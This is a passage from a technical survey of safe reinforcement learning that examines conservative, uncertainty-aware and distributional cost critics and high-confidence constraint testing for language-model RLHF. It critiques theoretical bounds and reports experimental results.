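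In the fourth week, CAL missed the return target in 17.26% of cases, a modest improvement on the 19.50% to 23.07% for four other algorithms. The gain in payments was much larger, with CAL reaching 226 on a normalised scale and the best of the others reaching 96. The constraint also differs from a limit on harm because revenue counts as negative cost, so every advertiser starts out in violation and remains there until it makes enough sales.

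### Why $k$ is not a confidence level

A mean plus a multiple of a standard deviation looks like the t-test bound from the first section, where the chosen confidence level determines the multiple. If the critics' errors were normally distributed and their disagreement measured the size of those errors, $k=0.5$ would give 69% confidence, and 95% confidence would require $k=1.645$.

But the disagreement measures only how much the networks' predictions depend on their starting weights. All the critics are trained on the same data, and an error they share adds nothing to the standard deviation. On PointButton2, where costs are rare, the raised estimate was still too low early in training. When the training data contain hardly any costs, each critic predicts almost none, and their predictions can be very similar.

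Averaging can have the opposite effect, making the result more cautious than the chosen $k$ suggests. The multiplier update averages the raised estimates over many states, and errors in different states partly cancel, while the added margins do not.

Wu and colleagues chose $k$ by experiment, using 0.8 for PointPush1 and 0.5 for every other benchmark task. The method includes no rule for choosing $k$ on a new task. Even a perfectly calibrated $k$ would address only the error in the average cost, so it would not control the violation probability $\delta$.

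### Raising the estimate during training

Instead of correcting the estimates afterwards, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, train a single critic to be too high. In their setting, a cost of 1 marks a failure that ends the episode, so a limit on the undiscounted average is already a chance constraint. The critic minimises

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}[Q(s,a)]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-\text{target}\big)^2\Big].$$

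The first bracket lowers the cost estimates for recorded actions and raises them for actions the current policy would take in the same states. The second is the usual fit to the data. The first bracket is adapted from conservative Q-learning, which learns from fixed data and keeps reward estimates low. Bharadhwaj and colleagues reversed the sign to keep cost estimates high.

For a critic that can give each action in a state its own value, the minimum has a simple form:

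$$Q(s,a)=\text{target}+\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{data}}(a\mid s)}-1\right).$$

Suppose the recorded data contains two actions equally often, and the new policy takes the first 90% of the time. With $\alpha=0.5$, the cost estimate for the first action rises by 0.4 and the estimate for the second falls by 0.4. Averaged over the new policy's actions, the estimate rises by 0.32. So the critic is pessimistic about the new policy's average cost, but not about the cost of every action. These shifts pull the policy back towards the behaviour in the data.

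The critic also screens actions before the agent takes them. The agent draws an action from its policy and takes it only if the estimated failure probability is at most

$$(1-\gamma)\,(\delta-\text{failure rate in the previous round}).$$

Otherwise it draws again, up to 100 times. If every candidate's estimate is above the threshold, it takes the candidate with the lowest one. The screen is strict: with $\gamma=0.99$, an allowed failure probability of 3% and a previous failure rate of 1%, the threshold is 0.0002. If 3% or more of the previous episodes failed, the threshold is zero or negative, so the agent will often have to take the lowest-estimate candidate after 100 draws.

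Without the limit of 100 draws, a critic with high enough estimates would reject every action, and the agent would never move. But Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the limit breaks their safety guarantee early in training, when the critic is least accurate.

### A bound of 140 on a probability

Their main theorem bounds the failure probability of the policy after each update. With probability at least $1-\eta$,

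$$\Pr(\text{failure})\le \delta+\zeta-\frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\sqrt{2D}\;\gamma A}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The term $\zeta$ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate, and $\Delta$ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates the risk of the policy's actions relative to the old policy's. $D$ limits how far the policy may move in one update, as measured by the KL divergence, a standard way to quantify how much two probability distributions differ. $A$ is the largest expected advantage in any state, where an action's advantage is its extra risk compared with the old policy's average action there.

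This is a rare theorem that covers both kinds of error, since it limits the failure probability of single episodes and holds with a stated confidence. Its last term, however, is enormous. With the discount factor of 0.99 and KL limit of 0.01 from the experiments, and a modest $A$ of 0.1, it comes to

$$\frac{\sqrt{0.02}\times 0.99\times 0.1}{0.0001}\approx 140 .$$

A bound of 140 on a probability is useless unless the overestimation term cancels it, which requires a $\Delta$ of 1.4. $A$ is unknown before the update, so the paper uses the safe value of 2. The last term is then 2,800, and cancelling it requires a $\Delta$ of 28. This is impossible if the critic's estimates lie between 0 and 1, as probabilities should, because $\Delta$ then cannot exceed 2.

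Smaller policy updates would not make the bound useful in practice. Bringing the last term down to 0.01 with $A=0.1$ would require a KL limit of about $5\times10^{-11}$, which is 200 million times smaller, and the policy would hardly change. A second theorem states that the total number of failures grows only with the square root of the number of training steps if the allowed failure rate shrinks over time, but its proof drops the same two terms by assuming they cancel.

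The case for the method therefore rests on its experiments. There were five simulated tasks:

- a point-shaped agent crossing a maze with traps, where 25 steps inside traps are fatal;
- a car in a similar maze;
- a robot arm pushing an upright block without toppling it;
- the same arm pushing a block without leaving a marked area;
- a four-legged robot walking without falling, starting from a controller that could already stand.

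With the allowed failure rate at 3% and four random seeds, the method had up to 50% fewer failures than earlier safe-exploration methods, with similar or better reward. CPO and an ensemble of 20 critics also got close to zero failures eventually, but they took longer. Results hardly changed across $\alpha$ values of 0.05, 0.5 and 5, so the strength of the penalty may matter less than the theorem suggests, and some of the benefit may come from screening actions.

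When Bharadhwaj and colleagues set the allowed failure rate to zero, quite a few failures still occurred, mostly early in training. Some early failures are unavoidable without prior knowledge, because a critic that learns only from failures needs examples of them to train on. After about 500 episodes, average failures had dropped below the chosen limits.

### When everything looks dangerous

A policy learns from the differences between the critic's cost estimates for different actions. Adding a constant to every estimate would preserve those differences, but steadily pushing the estimates upward during training may not. Suppose one action fails 2% of the time and another 30%, and the critic puts both near 100%. The estimated cost is over the limit, so the multiplier rises, but no multiplier can make the policy prefer the safer action when the two estimates are equal. Learning stalls even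 though the estimates are about as pessimistic as they can be.

Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to conservative safety critics in *Safe But Not Sorry*. On CarGoal2, where a simulated car must reach a goal among 20 hazards, they mapped predicted and true cost at different positions. The ordinary critic underestimated the extent of the hazards. The conservative critic spread predicted cost over the whole area, and its error in the slope of the cost map was 1.95, compared with 0.58 for the ordinary critic.

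Their Uncertain Safety Critic concentrates the pessimism where the critic is unsure. For each recorded step it estimates how strongly a small change to that data point would alter the critic's parameters. A large effect is a sign that little other data supports the prediction. The weight of the conservative penalty grows with the logarithm of this uncertainty and doubles if the predicted cost is above the average of the batch. (As printed, the penalty has the wrong sign: minimising it would lower the estimates for randomly drawn actions and raise those for recorded ones. The accompanying explanation requires the opposite, so this is probably a misprint.)

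Extra caution alone would leave the poorly known regions permanently off limits. A second step takes the most uncertain data points, gives each a new target cost averaged from its nearest well-predicted neighbours, with closer ones weighted more heavily, and moves the critic slightly towards that target. A further penalty prevents large jumps. The step assumes that cost varies smoothly. Where it doesn't, the new target can be wrong. For example, a position just over the edge of a drop could be given the low cost of the safe ground beside it.

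The error in the slope fell to 0.10, about 83% below the ordinary critic's. It is less clear whether the car became safer. The table shows the average costs and success rates of the finished policies over ten runs per task, with a budget of 5 throughout. In the Button tasks, the car must press the right button while avoiding hazards and wrong buttons.

| Critic | CarGoal2 cost | CarButton1 cost | CarButton1 success | CarButton2 cost | CarButton2 success |
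|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 31.2 | 0.0 | 50% | 0.0 | 0% |
| Conservative | 27.0 | 7.9 | 70% | 14.1 | 80% |
| Uncertain | 20.3 | 15.9 | 100% | 13.6 | 100% |

The Uncertain Safety Critic was the only one of the three that always completed the task, which supports the claim that uniform pessimism hinders learning. But its costs were roughly three to four times the budget on all three tasks, and on CarButton1 its average cost was twice that of the conservative critic. The ordinary critic's zero costs are also weak evidence of safety, because on CarButton2 its car never pressed the right button. None of these averages is precise, since there were only ten runs and the standard deviations were often larger than the means.

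During training, the new critic's average cost was within budget on two of six tasks and just over it on a third task (5.05 against a budget of 5). The conference version of *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) specifies that the reported cut in violations of about 40% is relative to an agent with no safety constraint on one task, CarButton1, where the average training cost fell from 9.50 to 6.01. The conservative critic's cost on that task was lower, at 5.57. Training with the new critic also took up to twice as long.

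### Remembering where the costs occurred

Gao and colleagues also raise the estimates selectively, but they use a record of past trouble in place of a measure of uncertainty. Their method, MICE, stores states in which the agent recently incurred a cost. Each new state gets an extra cost according to its similarity to the stored ones:

$$c^{I}=\sqrt{\sum_{i}\frac{\xi}{d_i^2+\xi}},\qquad \xi=0.001,$$

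where the sum runs over the nearest stored states and $d_i$ is the distance to each, measured after a random projection has compressed the states. With ten neighbours at a distance of 0.1, the extra cost is about 0.95. At a distance of 1 it is 0.10, and if the agent returns to exactly the same spot it is 3.16. (The method rescales these values before using them.) The critic's target becomes $c+\beta c^I+\gamma\hat Q(s',a')$, so predicted cost rises around known hazards and stays almost unchanged elsewhere.

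The weight $\beta$ adapts during training. After update $n$, with a step size $h$, it becomes

$$\beta_{n+1}=\max\Big(0,\ \gamma^{n}\big(\beta_n-h\,\epsilon_n/c^{I}\big)\Big),$$

where $\epsilon_n$ is the critic's estimate minus the true cost. An underestimate makes $\epsilon_n$ negative and pushes $\beta$ up, and an overestimate pushes it down. The true cost is unknown, so the algorithm uses the discounted costs from recent runs of the current policy.

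The factor $\gamma^n$ ensures that the critic eventually converges, but also removes the pessimism. With $\gamma=0.99$, the factor is 0.37 at the 100th update and 0.007 at the 500th, and it scales down new corrections along with old ones. Taken literally, the formula gives protection mainly early in training, when critics are worst, and an underestimate that appears later would go largely uncorrected.

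MICE cannot account for a hazard the agent has never met. It also favours recent experience to keep the stored states matched to the current policy, so an agent that has avoided a hazard for some time may lose its record of it. Gao and colleagues report far fewer violations during training than with existing methods, at comparable reward. They also bound the worst-case violation after an update, but this bound, like the cost limit, concerns expected cost.

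### Dropping the lowest predictions and limiting exploration

Off-policy agents often explore by shifting their actions towards those that might earn unusually high rewards, and underestimating the cost hides the danger when a shift leads somewhere unsafe. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) addresses both problems with an algorithm called COX-Q. Each of its five cost critics predicts a range of possible costs instead of one average (the next section explains such critics). The algorithm pools and sorts these predictions and can drop the lowest few, which raises the mean.

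COX-Q also limits how far exploration may shift an action. If the cost limit is 10, the predicted cost is 9, and the full shift would add 4, the agent makes only a quarter of the shift. If the predicted cost is already over the limit, the agent shifts only in directions that should not increase cost or reduce reward. All of this relies on the critics' predictions, and Li and colleagues note that COX-Q does not control exploration costs effectively early on, when those predictions are poor.

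Their most demanding test is simulated driving in traffic, where a collision, leaving the road and a serious rule violation each have a cost of 10. The costs are equal because, when leaving the road had a lower cost, the agent learned to drive off it to avoid collisions. After training, each policy drove 2,000 test episodes per scenario. The table compares COX-Q with CAL and with ORAC, an earlier exploration method that Li and colleagues combined with the same type of critic.

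| Scenario | Measure | CAL | ORAC | COX-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | Test collisions | 186 | 97 | 99 |
| | Test timeouts | 1 | 887 | 0 |
| | Unsafe events in training | 1,544 | 3,215 | 1,665 |
| Intersection | Test collisions | 23 | 18 | 12 |
| | Test timeouts | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| | Unsafe events in training | 739 | 3,589 | 1,123 |
| T-junction | Test collisions | 36 | 28 | 21 |
| | Test timeouts | 17 | 86 | 5 |
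| | Unsafe events in training | 1,675 | 3,837 | 1,794 |

COX-Q had fewer test collisions than CAL in every scenario. In overtaking, the difference is much too large to be explained by chance in the test episodes. The difference is less certain at the intersection and T-junction, and each policy comes from a single training run, so another random seed could change the order. ORAC had about as few collisions as COX-Q in overtaking, but it ran out of time in 44% of episodes. CAL had the fewest unsafe events during training in all three scenarios, which matters if training takes place on real roads.

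These tests counted collisions per episode, so they provide information about single episodes that average costs do not. The simulated intersection had 12 collisions in 2,000 episodes, which puts its collision rate below about 1% with 95% confidence, by the Clopper–Pearson bound. The cost limit was 0.01, which corresponds to one unsafe event per 1,000 episodes. COX-Q had 7 unsafe events per 1,000 episodes at the intersection and more than 50 in overtaking. Li and colleagues had set the limit close to zero to keep the constraint active throughout training.

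The driving runs did not drop any of the lowest cost predictions, so they don't provide evidence for that part of the method. Li and colleagues did drop some in speed-limited robot tasks, with ten random seeds each. In these tasks, COX-Q's test costs quickly fell to nearly zero, and its training costs stayed close to or below the limit, which is listed as 5 in the main text and 25 in the appendix. CAL and the other off-policy methods had higher training costs on at least one of these tasks.

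On five navigation tasks with a limit of 10, COX-Q's costs also ended below the limit. Dropping low predictions slowed learning too much on these tasks, so Li and colleagues used the average of the upper part of the predicted costs instead. Early in training, the critics still underestimated cost and the agents exceeded the limit. The new exploration rule made little difference because reward and cost conflicted in fewer than 10% of the early steps. Li and colleagues conclude that underestimation is the main obstacle when costs are rare. They suggest replaying costly steps more often during training so that the critics learn about them sooner.

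## Critics that predict the spread of costs

Most of the cost critics described so far predict only the average future cost, which can be the same whether or not a few episodes cost far more than the rest. A critic can instead learn the distribution of future costs, and training can then limit the highest-cost episodes directly.

### The average of the worst episodes

The usual quantity to limit is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst $\delta$ share of episodes:

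$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\delta(C)=\frac1\delta\int_{1-\delta}^{1}F^{-1}(u)\,du ,$$

where $F^{-1}(u)$ is the cost that a share $u$ of episodes stays at or below. With 100 test episodes and $\delta=0.05$, it is the average of the five highest costs. The worst-tenth averages in the first section are CVaR at a level of 10%.

Keeping CVaR within budget also enforces the chance constraint. If more than 5% of episodes cost over 25, then every episode in the worst 5% costs over 25, and so their average, the CVaR, is also over 25. A CVaR of at most 25 therefore means that at most 5% of episodes go over budget. It also keeps the overall average within budget, because the average over the worst 5% is at least as high as the average over all episodes.

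Meeting a chance constraint does not limit the average cost of the worst episodes, because the constraint limits how often episodes exceed the budget but not by how much. In one run by Tetteh and Fleming, 94% of test episodes stayed within a budget of 25, which meets a chance constraint that allows 10% to exceed it, but the worst tenth of episodes had an average cost of 116.

If episode costs are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then

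$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\delta=\mu+\frac{\varphi(z)}{\delta}\,\sigma ,$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $z$ is the point that a normal variable exceeds with probability $\delta$. At $\delta=0.05$ the factor is about 2.06. With $b=25$ and $\sigma=3$, the average may be at most about 18.8, compared with 20.07 for the chance constraint under the same assumption. At an average of 18.8, only about 2% of episodes go over budget.

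### WCSAC and the normal approximation

Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*, added a CVaR constraint to soft actor-critic, the off-policy algorithm mentioned in the previous section. Their Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic has one network for the mean $Q(s,a)$ of the discounted future cost and another for its variance $V(s,a)$. When the current state and action determine the cost of the step, the training target for the variance simplifies to

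$$V(s,a)=\gamma^2\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[V(s',a')\big]+\mathrm{Var}\big[Q(s',a')\big]\Big).$$

The first term is the variance that remains after the next step. The second is the variance due to not knowing which state comes next. For example, if the next state is equally likely to have an expected cost of 0 or 20, the second term is 100, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 10.

The algorithm puts $Q$ and $V$ into the formula for the CVaR of a normal distribution and uses the result wherever a Lagrangian method would use the average cost. In principle the constraint applies at every step, but the multiplier responds to the average of the estimates over recorded states, which can hide differences between starting situations. Suppose a policy always incurs a cost of 200 from one start in ten and none from the others. The cost from each start is certain, so the variance is zero everywhere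 and the estimates average 20, even though the worst tenth of episodes have a cost of 200 each.

Yang and colleagues tested WCSAC on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without crossing a hazard, with a cost limit of 15. The table shows averages over 300 test episodes from three training runs.

| Method | Mean cost | Average of worst tenth | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic, no cost limit | 21.7 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
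| Lagrangian version | 14.3 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
| WCSAC, limit on worst 90% | 4.2 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
| WCSAC, limit on worst 50% | 1.8 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| WCSAC, limit on worst 10% | 1.4 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

Each version of WCSAC met the limit it was trained with, but only the strictest version kept the cost of the worst tenth of episodes under 15, and it earned the least reward. Nearly all of its cost came from those episodes, so its episode costs were far from normally distributed.

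The CVaR formula for normally distributed costs can badly underestimate a heavy tail. If a policy costs 26 in 15% of its episodes and nothing in the rest, its mean is 3.9 and its standard deviation is 9.3, so the formula puts the average of the worst 5% at about 23. The policy passes with a budget of 25, although it violates the budget three times as often as allowed. By Cantelli's inequality, up to 19% of episodes can go over budget even if the critic's mean and variance are exact. The formula can also underestimate the severity of violations. For a policy that costs 50 in 5% of episodes and nothing in the rest, it gives a CVaR of 25, half the true value.

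### Quantile critics

*Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022) replaces the normal approximation in the group's earlier WCSAC with a network that predicts quantiles of the cost. The 95% quantile, for example, is the cost that 95% of outcomes stay at or below. Training penalises a prediction of this quantile that is too low 19 times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount, so the prediction settles where about 5% of the observed outcomes lie above it. Averaging the predicted quantiles between 95% and 100% gives the CVaR at 5%, whatever the shape of the distribution.

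Yang and colleagues compared the Gaussian and quantile critics on a toy problem in which some episodes ended early, so costs formed two clusters. When the limit applied to the worst tenth of episodes, only the quantile critic's policy met it.

Two harder navigation tasks had a budget of 25, this time on the average cost of the worst half of episodes. Such a limit only guarantees that at most half of the episodes go over budget. With the normal critic, even the mean costs were over budget, at 37 and 59. The multiplier had settled at a low value early on, apparently because the critic wrongly predicted that the policy was safe. With the quantile critic, the worst half averaged 22.6 and 20.1, but reward fell from 19.5 to 9.2 on one task and from 7.1 to 0.6 on the other.

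*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) identifies the same weakness in WCSAC. If the critic underestimates the tail early in training, the penalty on cost stays too small. Its own algorithm keeps the quantile critic but, as Tetteh and Fleming describe it, sets the multiplier from measured episode costs. *Tilted Quantile Gradient Updates for Quantile-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, by Li, Ruan and Geng, constrains a quantile directly. Requiring the 95% quantile of episode cost to be at most $b$ is the same as a chance constraint with $\delta=0.05$.

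Tetteh and Fleming tested both types of critic on four simulated walking and running robots with a cost budget of 25. With the normal critic, the cost in the worst tenth averaged 0 on HalfCheetah, 4.5 on Ant, 34 on Walker2d and 180 on Hopper. With their method, which uses quantile critics, it averaged 0 on HalfCheetah, 0.9 on Ant, 10.7 on Walker2d and 1.0 on Hopper. But when they changed the method to penalise the mean instead of the tail, it was just as safe on HalfCheetah and Hopper, the two robots they checked. The tail estimate may therefore not explain the good results.

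Quantile critics did not solve the navigation tasks with many hazards either. On PointGoal1, stronger penalties on the predicted tail brought reward close to zero, while the worst tenth still had an average cost above about 130. The PointPush1 policy in the first section, whose worst tenth had an average cost of 204, was also trained with quantile critics.

One reason for such gaps is that the critic predicts the discounted cost from a given state and action, not the undiscounted cost of a whole episode. The proof that CVaR bounds the violation probability requires the true CVaR of the episode cost, but a critic only estimates a related quantity.

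### Chance and scarce data

A critic that can represent any shape of cost distribution can still predict the wrong one, because it learns from limited data. Uncertainty caused by scarce data is called epistemic, and it shrinks as data accumulates. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the environment and in the policy's own choices, and more data does not remove it. A tail critic models the aleatoric uncertainty in costs, but its estimate is still subject to epistemic uncertainty.

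Suppose a policy costs 200 in 5% of its episodes and zero in the rest. About 36% of samples of 20 episodes contain no costly episode. A critic trained on such a sample learns that the mean, variance and every quantile of the cost are zero. Its prediction looks certain because it has no spread, although the true average cost of the worst 5% of episodes is 200. As with the ensembles in the previous section, comparing several critics may not reveal the error.

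Rare costs are the hardest to learn because so little of the data contains them. Estimating a violation probability of 1% with a standard error one-fifth as large as the probability takes about 2,500 episodes, and estimating a probability of 0.1% with the same relative error takes about 25,000. Rare costs can also be missing from many of the critic's updates. If one recorded step in 1,000 has a cost, a random batch of 256 steps contains no costly step 77% of the time.

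As the policy becomes safer during training, it produces fewer costly episodes, and the old ones come from policies that are no longer in use. Tetteh and Fleming drew a quarter of each batch from the 10% of recorded steps with the highest costs. This gives the critic more examples of harm, but it also makes harm look more common than it is when the same action only sometimes has a cost.

### Bellman distributional certificates

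For small environments, *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* accounts for both chance and scarce data. It bounds the violation probability itself, using the remaining budget that the method adds to the state. Let $q(s,\beta,h)$ be the probability that the budget runs out by the end if the agent is in state $s$ at step $h$ with $\beta$ left. If the policy takes action $a$ and this step uses up $w$ of the budget, then

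$$q(s,\beta,h)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\;q(s',\beta-w,h+1).$$

At the final step, $q$ is 1 if the budget has run out and 0 otherwise. Working backwards from there gives the violation probability of the whole policy. For example, if an action has a 90% chance of leading to a state with a 2% violation probability and a 10% chance of leading to a state with a 40% violation probability, the action's violation probability is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 40% = 5.8%.

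The transition probabilities $P$ are unknown, so the algorithm samples next states for every state and action and uses the most dangerous probabilities consistent with the samples. In the example, if the worse state's probability could be as high as 13% given the samples, the bound rises to 6.9%. As in OptPess-LP, the bounds hold for all policies at once.

With probability at least $1-\eta$, the returned policy has a violation probability of at most $\delta$. Apart from an allowance for the solver's error, its reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy that passes the rounded test with a margin $\rho$. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the number of sampled transitions required is

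$$d_0SA\left(\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}+\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\rho^2}\right),$$

where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions and $d_0$ is the largest number of states that can follow any action. The first term is the usual amount of data needed to learn a good policy without constraints, and the second pays for the safety guarantee. For 10 states, 4 actions, two possible next states, $\gamma=0.99$ and a margin of one percentage point, the safety term alone is 80 million transitions before constants. For a fixed $d_0$, a matching lower bound proves that no algorithm can improve on the formula by more than constants and logarithmic factors.

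The guarantee requires several assumptions:

- The states and actions form a finite list, and the rewards and costs are known.
- A simulator can start from any state and action.
- The number $d_0$ has a known bound.
- A solver can find a near-optimal policy among those that pass, which may take impractically long.

The budget also applies to discounted cost, so late harm counts for less.

The experiment used a simulated power grid with 14 nodes and a battery that the agent chose when to charge and discharge. The probability that the overload on the transmission lines exceeded its threshold could be at most 15%. The comparison method used Markov's inequality to limit the average overload. With 5,000 samples per state and action, the certificate method found the best permitted policy in all 60 trials. The comparison method returned no policy with 10,000 samples or fewer, and with a million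 its reward was still about 0.2% lower. On this problem, the certificate method therefore needed far less data but gained little reward.

### Comparing costs with a safe reference

*SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) works with neural networks and avoids estimating the tail. Before each policy update, it checks whether recent episode costs resemble those of a safe policy. It divides each cost by the budget and caps the result at 1, so every episode over budget counts as 1. An engineer specifies a safe reference distribution with some share of episodes at 0, a small share at 1, and a smooth curve for the rest. The default curve has a mean of about 29% of the budget.

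The discrepancy between the recent costs and the reference is

$$D=(a_0^\star-a_0)_+ +(a_1-a_1^\star)_+ +w\,K .$$

Here $a_0$ and $a_1$ are the observed shares of episodes at 0 and 1, the starred values are those of the reference, and $w$ is the share between 0 and 1. The first two terms count only changes for the worse. $K$ compares the costs between 0 and 1 with the smooth curve, using kernelized Stein discrepancy. For any suitable smooth function $f$, the average of $f'(x)+f(x)\,\frac{d}{dx}\ln p(x)$ is zero if the costs $x$ follow the reference density $p$. An average far from zero indicates a mismatch, and $K$ measures the largest mismatch over a family of functions. This does not require fitting a distribution to the observed costs.

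The algorithm then adds $\lambda D$ to the risk of the reference distribution, where $\lambda$ sets the strictness of the test. If the total is below a threshold, the next update improves reward. Otherwise it only reduces cost.

With costs capped, an episode just over budget counts the same as one at a hundred times the budget. SteinGate can therefore limit how often violations happen, but its test does not measure how severe they are.

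Each test also uses few episodes, 16 on two of the navigation tasks and 40 on the other two. If 5% of episodes go over budget, 44% of 16-episode batches contain no violation. When a batch has no violation and its average risk score is no higher than the reference's, the algorithm skips the discrepancy and relies on the measured risk alone. The theorem that each update keeps the risk within its limit requires many more episodes. With 16 episodes, its allowance for error in the observed shares, which range from 0 to 1, is 0.77 at 95% confidence. No finite $\lambda$ satisfies the theorem's condition unless the measured discrepancy is larger than 0.77.

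The measurements are more encouraging. The table covers the last fifth of training, with six runs per task and a budget of 25. Each cell gives the share of episodes within budget, then the average reward in those episodes. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (EVO) models rare high costs with extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large observations.

| Task | CPO | EVO | SteinGate |
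|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 25.8%, 19.2 | 98.8%, 3.7 | 98.7%, 9.8 |
| CarGoal1 | 25.7%, 22.9 | 99.7%, 3.2 | 99.8%, 12.7 |
| PointCircle1 | 77.5%, 47.2 | 99.0%, 44.3 | 99.2%, 46.2 |
| CarCircle1 | 57.8%, 18.2 | 99.5%, 15.6 | 99.7%, 16.8 |

SteinGate stayed within budget about as often as EVO and earned much more reward on the two Goal tasks. Some of the reward gap may come from EVO's settings, several of which Chemingui and colleagues had to choose because the published code did not document them.

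The share of episodes that go over budget does not determine the CVaR. On PointGoal1, 1.3% of SteinGate's episodes went over budget. If those episodes had an average cost of 200, they alone would bring the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes to 26, just over the budget.

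## Pessimistic training followed by a held-out test in language models

A language model's episode can be as short as one answer to one prompt, so researchers can easily test a trained model on thousands of new episodes. One method uses this to combine cautious training with a formal test before release. The setting resembles the drug-dosing problem, with the prompt as the situation and the answer as the action.

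### Safe RLHF

Many chat models go through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to give answers with a high predicted reward. A KL divergence penalty keeps it close to a reference model, usually the language model as it was before reinforcement learning.

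A single reward has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, which often conflict. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, separated the two. Crowdworkers ranked answers once for helpfulness and once for harm, and each ranking trained its own model. The cost model uses the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that people judge answer $y_1$ more harmful than answer $y_2$ to prompt $x$ is

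$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(c(x,y_1)-c(x,y_2))}} .$$

Comparisons determine only the differences between costs. Crowdworkers therefore also labelled each answer as safe or harmful, and training pushed the costs of harmful answers above zero and the costs of safe answers below zero.

Dai and colleagues first required a cost of at most zero for every answer to every prompt. Reinforcement learning cannot easily enforce that, so they limited the average cost instead, with $\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)]+d\le 0$, and used the Lagrangian method. Here $d$ is a constraint-tightening margin. They meant it to control the probability of harmful answers, but they gave no formula relating the two.

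After three rounds of training, crowdworkers labelled 2.45% of the answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, down from 53.08%. Each round also used new comparisons, and from the second round on, researchers added prompts written to provoke harmful answers, so the constraint accounts for only part of the drop.

### High-Confidence Safe RLHF

Safe RLHF gives no confidence level for whether the model meets its cost limit. Chittepu and colleagues added one in 2025 with a four-step method called High-Confidence Safe RLHF (HC-RLHF). It follows the Seldonian framework, so the probability that it returns an unacceptable model must be at most $\eta$.

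1. Split the prompts into a training set and a test set.
2. Train the model on the first set against a pessimistic version of the cost limit $\tau$.
3. Generate answers to the test prompts and compute an upper confidence bound on the average cost.
4. Return the model if the bound is at most $\tau$. Otherwise return "no solution found", and let the engineer decide whether to keep the old model or collect more data.

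The pessimistic limit in the second step is

$$\hat\mu+K\hat s\le\tau,\qquad K=4\,\frac{t_B}{\sqrt B}+2\,\frac{t_n}{\sqrt n},$$

where $\hat\mu$ and $\hat s$ are the mean and standard deviation of recent costs, $B$ is the batch size, $n$ is the number of test prompts, and $t_B$ and $t_n$ are factors from Student's t-distribution for the chosen confidence. The test in the last two steps, with the limit subtracted, is

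$$\bar C-\tau+t_n\frac{s}{\sqrt n}\le 0 ,$$

where $\bar C$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the $n$ test costs. (The printed algorithm omits the subtraction and compares the bound on the raw cost with zero. With $\tau=-12$, a model with an average cost of −1 could then pass.)

The experiments used 4,000 test prompts and a confidence error of 10%. If $B$ is 128, the number of answers the four processors generated per step, then $K$ is about 0.50. If $\tau$ is 0 and the costs have a standard deviation of 10, training aims for an average cost of −5 or lower, while the test accepts any measured average up to about −0.2.

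The training margin is about 24 times the test margin. Chittepu and colleagues made it large to allow for the many versions of the model tried on the same prompts during training. They chose the coefficients 4 and 2 by experiment.

Using the standard deviation as a measure of caution has a side effect, because it grows when answers are unusually safe as well as when they are unusually harmful. In the gradient, an answer's penalty falls with its cost only until the cost is $\hat s/K$ below the mean, and then it rises. With a mean of −5 and $\hat s/K = 20$, the penalty is lowest at a cost of −25, so an answer with a cost of −35 receives the same penalty as one with a cost of −15.

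### The proof needs only the test

HC-RLHF can return an unacceptable model only if the upper bound from the test is below the model's true average cost. For any model fixed before the test, that happens with probability at most $\eta$. This bound does not depend on how the model was trained, so the guarantee would also hold for a model trained with no margin or one with random weights.

The margin affects the chance of passing the test. The table assumes 4,000 prompts, a standard deviation of 10, a limit of 0 and a confidence error of 10%.

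| True average cost | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% |
| 0 | 10% |
| −0.1 | 26% |
| −0.2 | 49% |
| −0.4 | 89% |
| −1 | over 99.9% |

A model that reaches the training target of −5 is practically certain to pass. A much smaller margin would be enough if the training estimates were accurate.

The margin also affects how much one should trust a model that has passed. The theorem limits how often the whole procedure releases an unacceptable model, with "no solution found" counted as acceptable. It does not limit the share of released models that are unacceptable. Suppose that 95% of training runs end just above the limit and the other 5% end far below it. About 9.5% of all runs then release an unacceptable model and 5% release an acceptable one, so about two thirds of the released models are over the limit even though the guarantee holds. Training with a margin makes this situation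 much less likely, by an amount the theorem does not specify.

### Thirty trials and five thresholds

Chittepu and colleagues trained three open models, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B. At 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, these are small by current standards. To check the guarantee, they ran the whole procedure 30 times on the smallest model, each time with 1,000 resampled training prompts, a cost limit of 0 and an allowed failure rate of 10%. They then measured each returned model's average cost on a large separate set of prompts and found that none exceeded the limit.

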